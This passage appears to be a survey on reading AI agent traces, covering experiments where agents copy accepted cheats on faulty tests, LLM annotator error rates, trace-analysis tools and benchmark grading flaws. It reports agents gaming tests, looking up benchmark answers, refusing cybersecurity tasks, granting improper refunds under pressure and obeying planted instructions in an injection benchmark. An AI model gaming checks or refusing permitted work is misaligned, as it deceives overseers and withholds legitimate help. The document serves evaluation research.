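| **Agent in a team, empty record** | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 133 of 408 cheated (33%) |

The figures come from three experiments with slightly different sets of problems, but they clearly show that the difference came from the sentence and not from being in a team.

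Once the teams were working, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this difference may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that invites cheating produces both more cheats to see and more agents inclined to copy them. Vaid therefore planted the same cheat in many records and varied only the text about it. When the cheat was labeled "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%.

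Agents often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. Vaid treats the experiments as stronger evidence, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. The experiments also show that approval explains only part of the copying. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. The cheat also showed them working code, and no honest solution could pass the faulty test.

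The study's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Agents could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Since Vaid planted only one cheater per network, this gap could partly reflect differences between problems. The effect of warnings is better established, because Vaid decided which networks would get them. Three rounds after the first measurement, 30% of agents cheated in the networks without warnings, compared with 12% where honest agents had posted warnings.

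All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The size of these effects depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The method still involved reading. Software flagged possible cheats, and language models then read the flagged code to confirm them, without knowing which condition an agent was in.

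This kind of experiment gives an average over many agents, so it can't show why a particular one cheated. Since a few agents cheated without the acceptance sentence, one that cheated after reading it might have done so anyway. To find out, an analyst would have to replay that agent's run many times, with and without the sentence.

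## Using language models to read many traces

Comparing many runs means reading many traces. The experts who labelled Who&When spent about 27 minutes on each trace. At that rate, one person would need about 740 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, to label the 1,642 traces in the larger MAST dataset. Cemri and colleagues instead used an LLM annotator, a language model that applies a codebook to traces.

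### From a raw trace to a checked label

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines the practices of several research groups into one procedure. Analysts first cut each trace down to the parts relevant to their question. An annotator may need only the tool results to find failed commands, but the whole run to find a change of plan. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input, so analysts split long traces into pieces or summarise them first.

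The annotator then receives the codebook, with examples that fit each label and examples that don't. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category so that the annotator can report problems the codebook doesn't cover. The prompt also has to mark clearly where the trace begins and ends, because a model sometimes continues the task in the trace instead of grading it.

For each label, the annotator gives a reason, a step number and a quotation. Models sometimes report things that aren't in the trace, and a quotation makes this easy to check. Omissions need more care because a single passage may not show them. To show that the phone agent withheld information in the phone run, the annotator would have to quote both the documentation that contains the username rule and the phone agent's report that leaves it out.

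Finally, people label a sample of the traces without seeing the model's labels, and the analysts compare the two sets. The sample should include traces the model did not flag, so that the analysts can find what it missed. Analysts who switch models need to repeat the check, because the new model may apply the same codebook differently.

Dubois and colleagues tried the procedure with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for reading traces, after some agents scored unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. They suspected that the agents were refusing the tasks. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording. A language model that sorted whole traces by degree of refusal did much better, with an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples for whether an agent had refused.

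Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so this score is a poor guide to performance on harder labels. After seeing the results, the researchers also widened the definition to include indirect refusals, in which an agent gives up and claims the task is impossible. The 0.998 applies to the original definition.

### How often MAST's annotator is wrong

The MAST annotator ran on o1, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the state of the art. It received the trace, the definitions of the failure modes and, in one version, some labelled examples from the human study. Cemri and colleagues compared both versions with human labels on traces they had held back:

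| Measure | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Precision (share of the model's labels that were right) | 0.68 | 0.833 |
| Recall (share of the human labels that the model found) | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy over all yes/no decisions | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Suppose the version with examples flags 100 runs for a failure mode. With a precision of 0.833, about 83 of those labels are right and 17 are wrong. Those 83 are 77% of the runs that have the failure mode, so about 108 runs have it (83 / 0.77), and the version with examples missed about 25 of them.

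The total of 100 is close to the true 108 because most of the false labels and missed cases cancel out, but the annotator still mislabeled 42 runs. The total may be good enough to estimate roughly how common the problem is. However, a developer who picks one run from the list has about a one in six chance of investigating a problem that isn't there.

This calculation assumes that the error rates carry over to new traces and are the same for every failure mode. It also depends on how common the mode is. The published figures imply that a mode was present in about 16% of the test decisions, and that the annotator wrongly flagged about 2.9% of the cases where it was absent. If the annotator kept the same recall and the same rate of false alarms, 1,000 new runs would give these results:

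| Runs that have the mode | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 28 | 43 |
| 160 | 123 | 24 | 147 |
| 400 | 308 | 17 | 325 |

The total for the rare mode is more than twice the true number, and most of its labels are false. The total for the common mode is about a fifth too low. Information withholding, the failure mode in the phone run, makes up only 0.85% of the labels in the larger dataset, so many of the information withholding labels could be false alarms.

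The test was also small. Cemri and colleagues count 21 traces with human labels. Even if the test had used all 21, it would have covered about 300 yes/no decisions, and a failure mode would have been present in fewer than 50 of them. A recall of 0.77 measured on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The paper's kappa of 0.79 for two unseen systems measures agreement between people, not the language model's accuracy.

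Other studies suggest that error rates depend heavily on what the annotator looks for. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a language model and a human reviewer separately checked about 224 traces of multi-agent industrial work for fabricated content. The reviewer agreed with the model on about 65% of traces in one group and 60% in another. Agreement was moderate or better for factual and procedural errors, but only slight for errors of logic and reference.

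Models also disagree with one another, especially when they have to pick one step out of many. For *ReCast*, three models each named the root cause in 1,496 failed traces. All three agreed on 766 (51%), two agreed on another 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, 91% with a kappa of 0.82, between two models that answered fixed questions about a trace. Neither result shows how often the models were right.

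### Insights Generator: finding patterns and testing them

An annotator with a fixed codebook mostly finds problems that someone has already defined. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for new ones. Its "scout" agents read a sample of traces and propose patterns. An orchestrator chooses the most promising, and "investigator" agents test each one across the whole collection. The investigator marks the pattern as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and supplies a count, a list of traces and quotations. Only confirmed patterns go into the report.

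An agent that answered expert-level questions used Python and gave a wrong answer in 112 runs. In 94 of these (84%), the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. The researchers could confirm the count of 112 from recorded data, but the count of 94 depends on a model's judgement. The finding is also less surprising than it sounds, because when code runs without errors and the answer is still wrong, the code will often have calculated the wrong thing.

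The main test was whether the reports help people repair agents. Twelve software engineers each had 90 minutes to improve the harness of an agent that edits spreadsheets. Half received a report from Insights Generator, and half received one from a simpler team of Claude Code agents. On 100 new tasks, the agent's success rate was 27.0% before the changes. It rose to 57.4% after changes by the engineers with the Insights Generator report and to 43.2% after changes by those with the Claude Code report.

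The difference between the groups was statistically significant. But everyone in a group received the same report, so the study directly compares only the two reports, not the systems that wrote them. No group worked without a report, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from reading traces.

A second experiment suggests that reading traces may have contributed fairly little. Manglik and colleagues had a programming agent improve a spreadsheet harness over several rounds. With no traces and no report, the agent raised the success rate from a little over 40% to 78%. With reports from Insights Generator, the rate reached 84%.

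Results were weaker on long professional tasks in law, banking and consulting. Sixteen engineers took part. The success rate rose from 19.4% to 20.5% with Insights Generator, which is one or two extra tasks out of 144, and fell to 18.4% with the simpler system.

An analysis cost about $44 on average for the two collections of shorter traces, or roughly 16 cents a trace, and took 48 minutes. An analysis of the longer professional tasks cost $174. All the traces came from single agents, so the study doesn't show how well the system finds coordination failures.

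### Transect: linking labels to their source

AISI released Transect, an open-source package built on Inspect Scout, in October 2026. It puts the events of a long run on one timeline, with labels for what the agents were doing, and a reader can follow each label back to the steps it came from (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). Ordinary software extracts recorded facts, such as how many tokens each step used and when a subagent started. Language models add the labels, using definitions that the analyst supplies.

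The researchers tried it on a run of almost 13 million tokens. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper about it. The orchestrator launched 79 subagents, which generated 89% of the tokens.

Opus 4.7 also labelled the orchestrator's 580 outputs, reading each one five times. It labelled 56 as reflecting on progress but only 2 as forming hypotheses. Similarly, about three-quarters of the tokens spent on new work went into writing and reviewing the manuscript, while developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000 tokens out of 14.5 million.

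The agent may have formed hardly any hypotheses, or the annotator may have overlooked some in outputs that mostly did something else, since each output could have only one main label. Some of the thinking may also have happened in the subagents. In both outputs labelled as hypotheses, the orchestrator handed theoretical work to a subagent. By default, Transect labels a subagent by its instructions, so one that was asked to survey the literature but spent its run fixing code would still be labelled as surveying the literature.

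The five readings agreed completely on 82% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this measures consistency and not accuracy, which would require independent human labels. They didn't collect any for this run, so nobody knows the annotator's error rate.

Some of the most useful results didn't need a model's judgement. Searches of public research-paper databases confirmed 20 of the agent's 46 references, compared with 60 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. A missing entry doesn't prove the agent invented the reference, but it gives reviewers a reason to check it.

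The software also found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written. About two-thirds involved files in the manuscript folder. Transect couldn't establish a purpose for 558 of the 922. An analyst could use such records to fill in the "told" entries of a belief table.

If the same task has several attempts and the user doesn't choose between them, Transect selects the earliest successful one by default. Anyone who uses it to study failures should change this setting.

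### Tools for a human reader

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's readings to guide a developer through several runs of the same task. It divides the task into milestones, such as "found the share price", and shows which runs reached each one. The model proposes the milestones from the orchestrator's messages, and the developer corrects them. The developer can then select a milestone, compare the actions that led up to it and open the original records.

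In the main example, the agent team Magentic-One failed five times to rebalance an investment portfolio. The milestones showed that the runs had failed at different stages. According to a model's summary, some runs had repeated the same web searches, while more successful ones had switched to writing a script that fetched the prices. When the developer opened the records, she found that a website had blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA, a test to keep out automated visitors. She suggested that the orchestrator detect such obstacles and change its approach sooner.

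Five other developers then worked through the same example and said the display saved them time. None of them used ordinary logs for comparison, so their comments are weak evidence that InconLens makes diagnosis faster or more accurate.

Other tools focus on searching and sorting traces. Docent, from Transluce, helps users find broken tasks, faults in the harness and unexpected behaviour. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces Inspect Scout, which lets analysts write their own annotators and run them over a whole collection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also builds such tools, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using them to find agents that cheated on CAISI's tests.

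### Trying prompts until a pattern appears

An analyst can change the model, the prompt, the labels or the length of each passage and rerun the annotator, often within the hour. Each choice may be reasonable, but an analyst who tries enough of them will probably find a difference that looks significant. If two groups of runs don't really differ, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one that looks significant at the usual 5% level.

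Pilditch and colleagues recommend fixing the labels before reading the runs being compared, and testing them on traces that weren't used to write them. Transect keeps the prompts, settings and individual answers, so another analyst can see how the researchers reached a result. It doesn't prevent researchers from developing and testing labels on the same traces. The study doesn't measure whether these safeguards reduce false findings.

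Insights Generator's separate testing stage only partly protects against patterns that appear by chance. Its scouts are instructed to sample 50 to 200 traces, and the collections in the study had between 236 and 296, so the investigators may have tested many patterns largely on the same traces in which they were found. Keeping half of the traces hidden from the scouts would make the test more convincing.

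### Errors shared by the reader and the agent

In Transect's example, the same model did the research and labelled it, so it may have had the same blind spots in both jobs. Dubois and colleagues also warn that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models.

If a language model annotator favors models from its own company, that could affect comparisons in the MAST dataset. Cemri and colleagues report that MetaGPT had 39% fewer system-design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The annotator, o1, came from the same company as GPT-4o, so part of the difference might be bias. Human labels on a sample of runs from each model would help determine whether it is.

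A common safeguard is to add a model from another developer. Manglik and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare reports from different systems, then repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4. The two models ranked the systems in nearly the same order on two benchmarks and in a broadly similar order on the third. On the first two, Opus chose Insights Generator's reports in 76% of their comparisons and the simpler team of agents' reports in 61% of theirs.

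But twelve human experts rated individual findings from those two systems almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The experts disagreed a good deal among themselves, and the models had judged whole reports rather than individual findings. Even so, the result shows why agreement between two models can't replace a comparison with people.

### Convincing findings without support

Language models can write a plausible explanation for almost any failure. Manglik and colleagues checked the evidence cited in their reports on two benchmarks. All 951 cited traces existed, but only 62% of the quotations on one benchmark and 41% on the other matched the trace word for word. The rest may be paraphrases, but the check couldn't confirm that. Software can reject inexact quotations automatically, so there is little reason to accept them.

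A quotation can be exact and still not support the conclusion, as with the ambiguous "Invalid credentials" in the phone run. Manglik and colleagues therefore had a language model read up to three of the traces cited for each finding and decide whether they supported it. The model rated about 82% of the findings from all the systems as fully supported. This figure is only an estimate, because the model's ratings may be wrong.

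The researchers then removed unsupported findings from some of Insights Generator's reports and asked models to compare the versions. The models preferred the unfiltered version in 13 of 16 comparisons. A developer who asks a language model to choose the better report may therefore get the one with more unsupported findings.

Analysts can also limit hindsight bias by hiding the outcome from the annotator, as Pitre and colleagues did for some of their debates. Checking the output's format gives little protection against wrong labels. Every record in the 95-run study by Wang and colleagues passed such a check, which shows only that the labels came from the permitted list.

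### Details lost in summaries

A short summary can leave out the fact that explains the failure. By default, Transect's built-in labels for phases of a run use excerpts of at most 300 characters from each message. InconLens builds its milestones only from the orchestrator's messages, which would leave out the username rule in the phone run.

Both tools deal with this by linking their summaries to the original records. In the CAPTCHA example, the summary described the repeated searching, but the developer had to open the records to find out what had blocked the searches.

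Insights Generator offers some evidence that examining individual traces helps. When the researchers removed its tool for extracting chosen details from every trace, the automatically repaired agent solved 19 of the 144 professional tasks, compared with 34 with the tool. The unmodified agent averaged about 31. Each version had only one trial, but no other component's removal changed the score by more than the usual variation between runs.

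## Which claims a reading supports and which need scores or experiments

One trace is enough to show that the phone agent left out the username rule, but not that agents often leave out such things or that the run would have succeeded if the supervisor had known the rule. The table separates seven kinds of claim, each with an example based on the phone run.

| Claim | Example | What a reading contributes | What an outcome score contributes |
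|---|---|---|---|
| Something happened | The phone agent's report left out the rule | The passage itself | Only how the run ended |
| Events came in a certain order | The agent received the rule before it tried to log in | Step numbers | Nothing |
| A mechanism operated in this run | The supervisor lacked the rule, so it kept sending the wrong username | Evidence for and against rival explanations | Confirmation that the run failed |
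| Something happens at a certain rate | One run in ten fails this way | A label for every trace in a random sample | The share of runs that fail for any reason |
| One system does it more than another | A different team withholds information less often | Labels for both teams under the same rules | Which team succeeds more often |
| Something caused the failure | Adding the rule would have raised the chance of success | Candidates worth testing | The result of the experiment |
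| It will recur in new systems | A team built on a newer model will fail in the same way | A definition to look for | Whether the new team still fails |

### What happened, and in what order

A single quotation can prove that something happened, so reading is well suited to finding rare and serious events. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent that deletes a database. Anyone can check a suspected deletion by hand, so the main concern is deletions that the search missed.

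An outcome score may not distinguish a harmful action from a harmless failure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a paper on the public agent ranking HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. In the traces behind the ranking, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong card.

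Showing that something never happens is much harder than showing that it sometimes does. If a reader finds no deletions in 50 randomly chosen traces, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate about one in 20 such samples would contain no deletions.

Even an exact quotation can mislead if the trace is wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined 2,334 of HAL's records from τ-bench Airline, the flight-booking part of the customer-service benchmark. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions also included the grader's. The grader carries out the reference solution in the agent's own environment to work out what the database should look like, and the software had added those actions to the agent's list. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the list showed the complete correct sequence. Some of the grader's actions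 were in the middle of the list, so a reader who trimmed only the end would still have credited the agent with them. Liu separated the agent's actions from the grader's by comparing the list with the model's original outputs.

The order of events is harder to establish when agents work at the same time, because agent A's step 12 may come before or after agent B's step 9. To decide whether B ignored a warning from A, a reader needs the "told" entry of a belief table, which gives the step at which the warning reached B.

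### Four tests for explaining a single run

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a single war or election. One of their methods, process tracing, uses evidence from inside the case to compare rival explanations. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, distinguished four tests of such evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts them by whether passing the test is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation:

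- A **straw-in-the-wind** test is neither necessary nor sufficient. It makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible.
- A **hoop** test is necessary. An explanation that fails it is out, but one that passes may still be wrong.
- A **smoking-gun** test is sufficient. Passing it strongly supports an explanation, while failing it does little harm.
- A **doubly decisive** test is both, so it confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

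Bayes' rule shows why a pass and a failure can carry such different weight. Suppose an explanation starts with a 50% chance of being right. If a reader finds a clue, the new probability is

Pr(clue if right) / (Pr(clue if right) + Pr(clue if wrong))

With some invented percentages, the tests work out like this:

| Test | Chance of the clue if the explanation is right | Chance of the clue if it is wrong | Probability after finding the clue | Probability after not finding it |
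|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

When a passage merely fits an explanation, the explanation has often passed only a hoop test. Passing raises its probability from 50% to 66% here, whereas failing would have nearly refuted it.

### The tests applied to a short trace

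In this invented run, a user wants to know the total of all invoices overdue on 31 March. The correct answer is €48,200.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the data agent for "the total of overdue invoices" |
| 2 | Data agent | Writes "No date given, using today's", runs a query for 12 April and gets €61,700 |
| 3 | Data agent | Reports "€61,700 overdue" |
| 4 | Writer | Tells the user that €61,700 was overdue on 31 March |

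If the writer changed the figure, it must have received a different number from the one it wrote. It received €61,700, the same number, so this explanation fails a hoop test, and that one passage is enough to reject it.

The data agent could have ignored the date only if the date was in its input. The recorded input contains only the orchestrator's request, which has no date, so this explanation fails too. If the trace had stored only the agents' outputs, a reader could not have been sure that the date was missing from the input.

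**The orchestrator left out the date, so the data agent used the wrong one.** This explanation passes a hoop test, since it would be false if the request had included the date. That doesn't show that the omission mattered, because the data agent might have used the current date anyway. The agent's note, "No date given, using today's", is closer to a smoking gun, because the agent would be unlikely to write it if the missing date had made no difference. The lack of such a note would have proved little, since agents often act without giving a reason. If the orchestrator had also left details out of other requests, that would be a straw in the wind, which is only weak support for the explanation.

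**The invoice records were wrong.** An analyst can test this by running the query on the saved records for 31 March. If the result is exactly €48,200, the records are fine and the wrong date accounts for the whole error. Any other result means the date isn't the full explanation. This is about as close to a doubly decisive test as a reader can get. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, but people who study software can often recalculate a result.

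The recalculation explains the wrong number, but only a replay could show whether the data agent would have used the right date if the orchestrator had supplied it.

Readers can disagree about which test a clue provides. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which one suspect in a savage murder is a timid man. A reader who believes a timid man could never commit such a crime will rule him out, while one who thinks it unlikely will still consider him a suspect. In the invoice run, a reader who trusts the reason the agent gave in its note will treat the note as a smoking gun, but one who knows that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it may treat the note as a straw in the wind. Writing down the assumption helps because another reader can then challenge it.

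The tests also compare only the explanations someone has thought of. Rejecting three of four explanations supports the fourth only if the right one was among them.

### How often something happens

Dubois and colleagues recommend exploring traces by hand before measuring anything, but they don't count exploration as rigorous evidence. To estimate a rate, an analyst needs a random sample and a label for every trace in it.

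In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues traced 21 of 50 failures, or 42%, to wrong expectations about a partner's work. They give Wilson intervals for their success rates, and the same formula suits this share. With *n* traces, an observed share *p* and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the 50 traces were a random sample, the interval runs from about 29% to 56%. The next most common cause, broken commitments, had 16 traces and an interval from 21% to 46%. The two intervals overlap, so either cause could be more common in the full set. With four times as many traces and the same share, the first interval would narrow to between 35% and 49%.

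Those intervals assume that every label is right. Suppose the 21 labels came from an annotator that finds 77% of real cases and wrongly flags 2.9% of the others, roughly the rates of MAST's annotator. The estimated true share is then (0.42 − 0.029) / (0.77 − 0.029), or 53%, and the interval widens to between 36% and 71%. Uncertainty about the annotator's error rates would widen it further.

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded suspiciously fast and cases from rare but important groups. Choosing traces this way helps analysts find problems, but it distorts simple counts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs failed, and an analyst reads 25 failures and 25 successes. If a behaviour appears in 15 of the failures and 5 of the successes, it appears in 40% of the traces read. Weighting each group by its real size gives an estimate of 24% for all runs (0.1 × 60% +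 0.9 × 20%).

### Comparing two systems

Two systems with similar success rates may need different repairs, because a success rate combines many kinds of failure into one number. Cemri and colleagues compared MetaGPT and ChatDev, two simulated software companies, on the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

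Suppose ChatDev's traces contained 100 design failures, 100 coordination failures and 50 verification failures. MetaGPT's would then contain 32 to 40 design failures, 32 to 40 coordination failures and 78 verification failures. MetaGPT's total would be about 150, compared with ChatDev's 250, but anyone who saw only the totals would miss that MetaGPT had more verification failures. Either system could have the higher success rate, depending on which of these failures ruined the program. MetaGPT's developers would do best to work on testing, while ChatDev's would gain more from clearer specifications and better coordination.

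Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's written procedures keep its agents on task, and that ChatDev benefits from having separate phases for review and testing. Both explanations are plausible, but the systems differ in other ways. A run that goes wrong early may also include little checking for an annotator to criticise.

A language model labeled all 200 of these traces, and no person checked which of the programs worked. If the model is better at spotting verification failures in MetaGPT's traces than in ChatDev's, part of the 1.56 figure comes from the labeling rather than from the systems.

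Kirgis and colleagues found another difference that scores did not show. In 13 of the τ-bench Airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally likely to complete a task in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### What outcome scores do better

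Scoring agents is cheap compared with having experts read their traces. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The true cost may be lower, because Liu found that HAL's software had counted some model calls twice. At the pace of the Who&When annotators, one expert would need nearly five years of full-time work to read the traces from all these attempts.

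Scoring many runs makes comparisons much more precise. On CooperBench's 652 tasks, GPT-5's success rate was 20 percentage points lower as a pair than alone, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. Nobody could have measured that gap by reading 50 failures. Kapoor and colleagues also found from scores that giving a model more room to reason did not improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Someone who read the long, careful reasoning in the traces might not have guessed this.

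A good automatic test also gives the same result each time it runs on the same output, and an agent can't change that result by claiming that the bug "has been resolved". But human readers and language models can both mistake a confident report for a correct one.

Two scores are comparable only if the same version of the grader produced them. When τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, corrected its grading of banking tasks, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth, although its recorded runs hadn't changed. The benchmark announced the correction and published the scores from before and after it.

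### Scores that reading showed to be wrong

Kapoor and colleagues paid for runs with a ready-made agent from τ-bench's official code. A language model's reading of the traces later showed that some of the worked examples in the agent's prompt were actual tasks from the test, so the team withdrew the agent's results.

Reading the traces from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, showed that some scores were too high and others too low. In eight cases an agent found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the research, which inflated its score. Agents also had conflicting instructions for when they couldn't find an answer. The benchmark's were to return a blank, but the harness's were to return some text and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader lowered their scores by counting the explanation as a wrong answer.

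Kirgis and colleagues found a larger problem in τ-bench Airline. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the traces and judged whether the benchmark should have accepted the result, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed:

- In nine, the reference solution conflicted with the policy that the agent had to follow.
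- Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions.
- Eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% (10.4 of 50) to 40.0% (10 of 25). The share rose because the number of tasks halved while the number of passes hardly changed. The agents had reliably passed almost none of the flawed tasks, which fits the view that those tasks were close to impossible. However, the search for flawed tasks began with ones that agents failed, so it was less likely to find tasks that let wrong answers pass. Removing some of those would have lowered the scores.

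Liu's audit of HAL shows how a missing grade can look like a lack of skill. Across nine models, HAL's general-purpose agent trailed an agent written for τ-bench by 13 points on the airline tasks that involve the database. The grader runs only if the conversation formally ends. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped, the simulated customer didn't reply with the expected end marker, and the harness recorded a zero. So the grader checked only 51% of the general-purpose agent's runs, compared with 98% of the other agent's.

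Liu used the stored actions to grade the remaining runs under the same rule, without rerunning any agent. The general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap disappeared.

Most of the gain from the correction came from tasks where the right outcome was an unchanged database, which an agent can pass without helping the customer at all. On tasks that required a change, the pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%, although in all 23 newly passed runs the agent had made the required change itself. The general-purpose agent still trailed with seven of the nine models, though several of those gaps were small enough to be inconclusive. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and now mark the agent's published scores as a lower bound.

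Kirgis and colleagues collect similar cases from other groups. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tests run by the research organisation METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench. These cases show that serious errors occur in well-known benchmarks, but people publish the striking cases, so we can't infer from them how often a typical score is wrong.

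### What caused a failure

A behaviour that is correlated with success may not have caused it. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results, for example by writing tests, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may well help, but agents may also have more time to check on easy tasks, and stronger models may check more and succeed more for other reasons.

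Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a risk ratio, which is the success rate of runs that show a behaviour divided by the success rate of runs that don't. With enough data, a regression can then adjust for differences between tasks and models, but not for differences that nobody recorded. They therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

A benchmark's design can also produce a high percentage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied ActBench, a safety test in which attackers plant instructions where an agent will read them. Among 9,199 runs in which the attack worked, 84.9% involved an instruction planted in a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of the tasks delivered the instruction that way. The high percentage is therefore not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour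 it aimed at, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so we can't tell from the data whether service responses are more or less dangerous than local files.

To find out, an experimenter could plant the same instruction in both places and compare how often the agent obeys. The experiment would still need an outcome score, and probably some reading of the traces to confirm that the agent had seen the instruction.

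### Whether it will happen again

An experiment supports claims only about the systems it tested. Claiming that a new team will fail in the same way requires running that team, scoring it and reading a sample of its traces.

Percentages can go out of date quickly. The 20-point gap on CooperBench had shrunk to 5 points with GPT-5.5, though in a somewhat different set-up. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newest of these came out after the models used for MAST, but developers have since replaced them too.

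Findings about a test stay valid longer than findings about a model. For example, if a task's reference solution breaks the policy it is supposed to follow, every agent that obeys the policy will fail that task until someone corrects the solution.

### Objections to reading

**Hindsight.** A reader who knows that a run failed can nearly always find a mistake to blame. Analysts can reduce this bias by hiding the outcome and by reading successful runs too, as in the study of debates. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the benchmark's verdict from their language-model judges but supplied the reference answer, so a judge could often have worked out the verdict. Showing a reader only the first 20 steps would be a fairer way to judge whether an agent should have noticed an error at step 20.

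Experts disagree about which step was to blame for a failure, and some labels have poor agreement. This is a serious objection to claims that depend on judgement, but much less so to a claim such as "the date was not in the data agent's input". Independent groups can also reach similar results. Kirgis and colleagues learned after finishing their work that another team had already reported many of the same flaws in τ-bench Airline. Scores also involve judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

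A vivid trace is easy to remember but may be unusual. Dubois and colleagues advise basing conclusions on figures for the whole set of traces and using individual examples only as illustrations. They also say that people who check a language model's labels should not know what result the researcher expects.

**Older models.** This objection is right about rates, but it has less force against definitions or the discovery of a broken task.

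Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluator with a fixed budget usually gains more from reading a few traces closely than from additional runs. That seems too general. If the grader works and the question is which of two systems succeeds more often, more runs are more useful. But if the grader skips half of one agent's runs, ten times as many runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. An evaluator could therefore read a few passes and failures from each system first, confirm that the grader ran on all of them, and spend the rest of the budget on runs.
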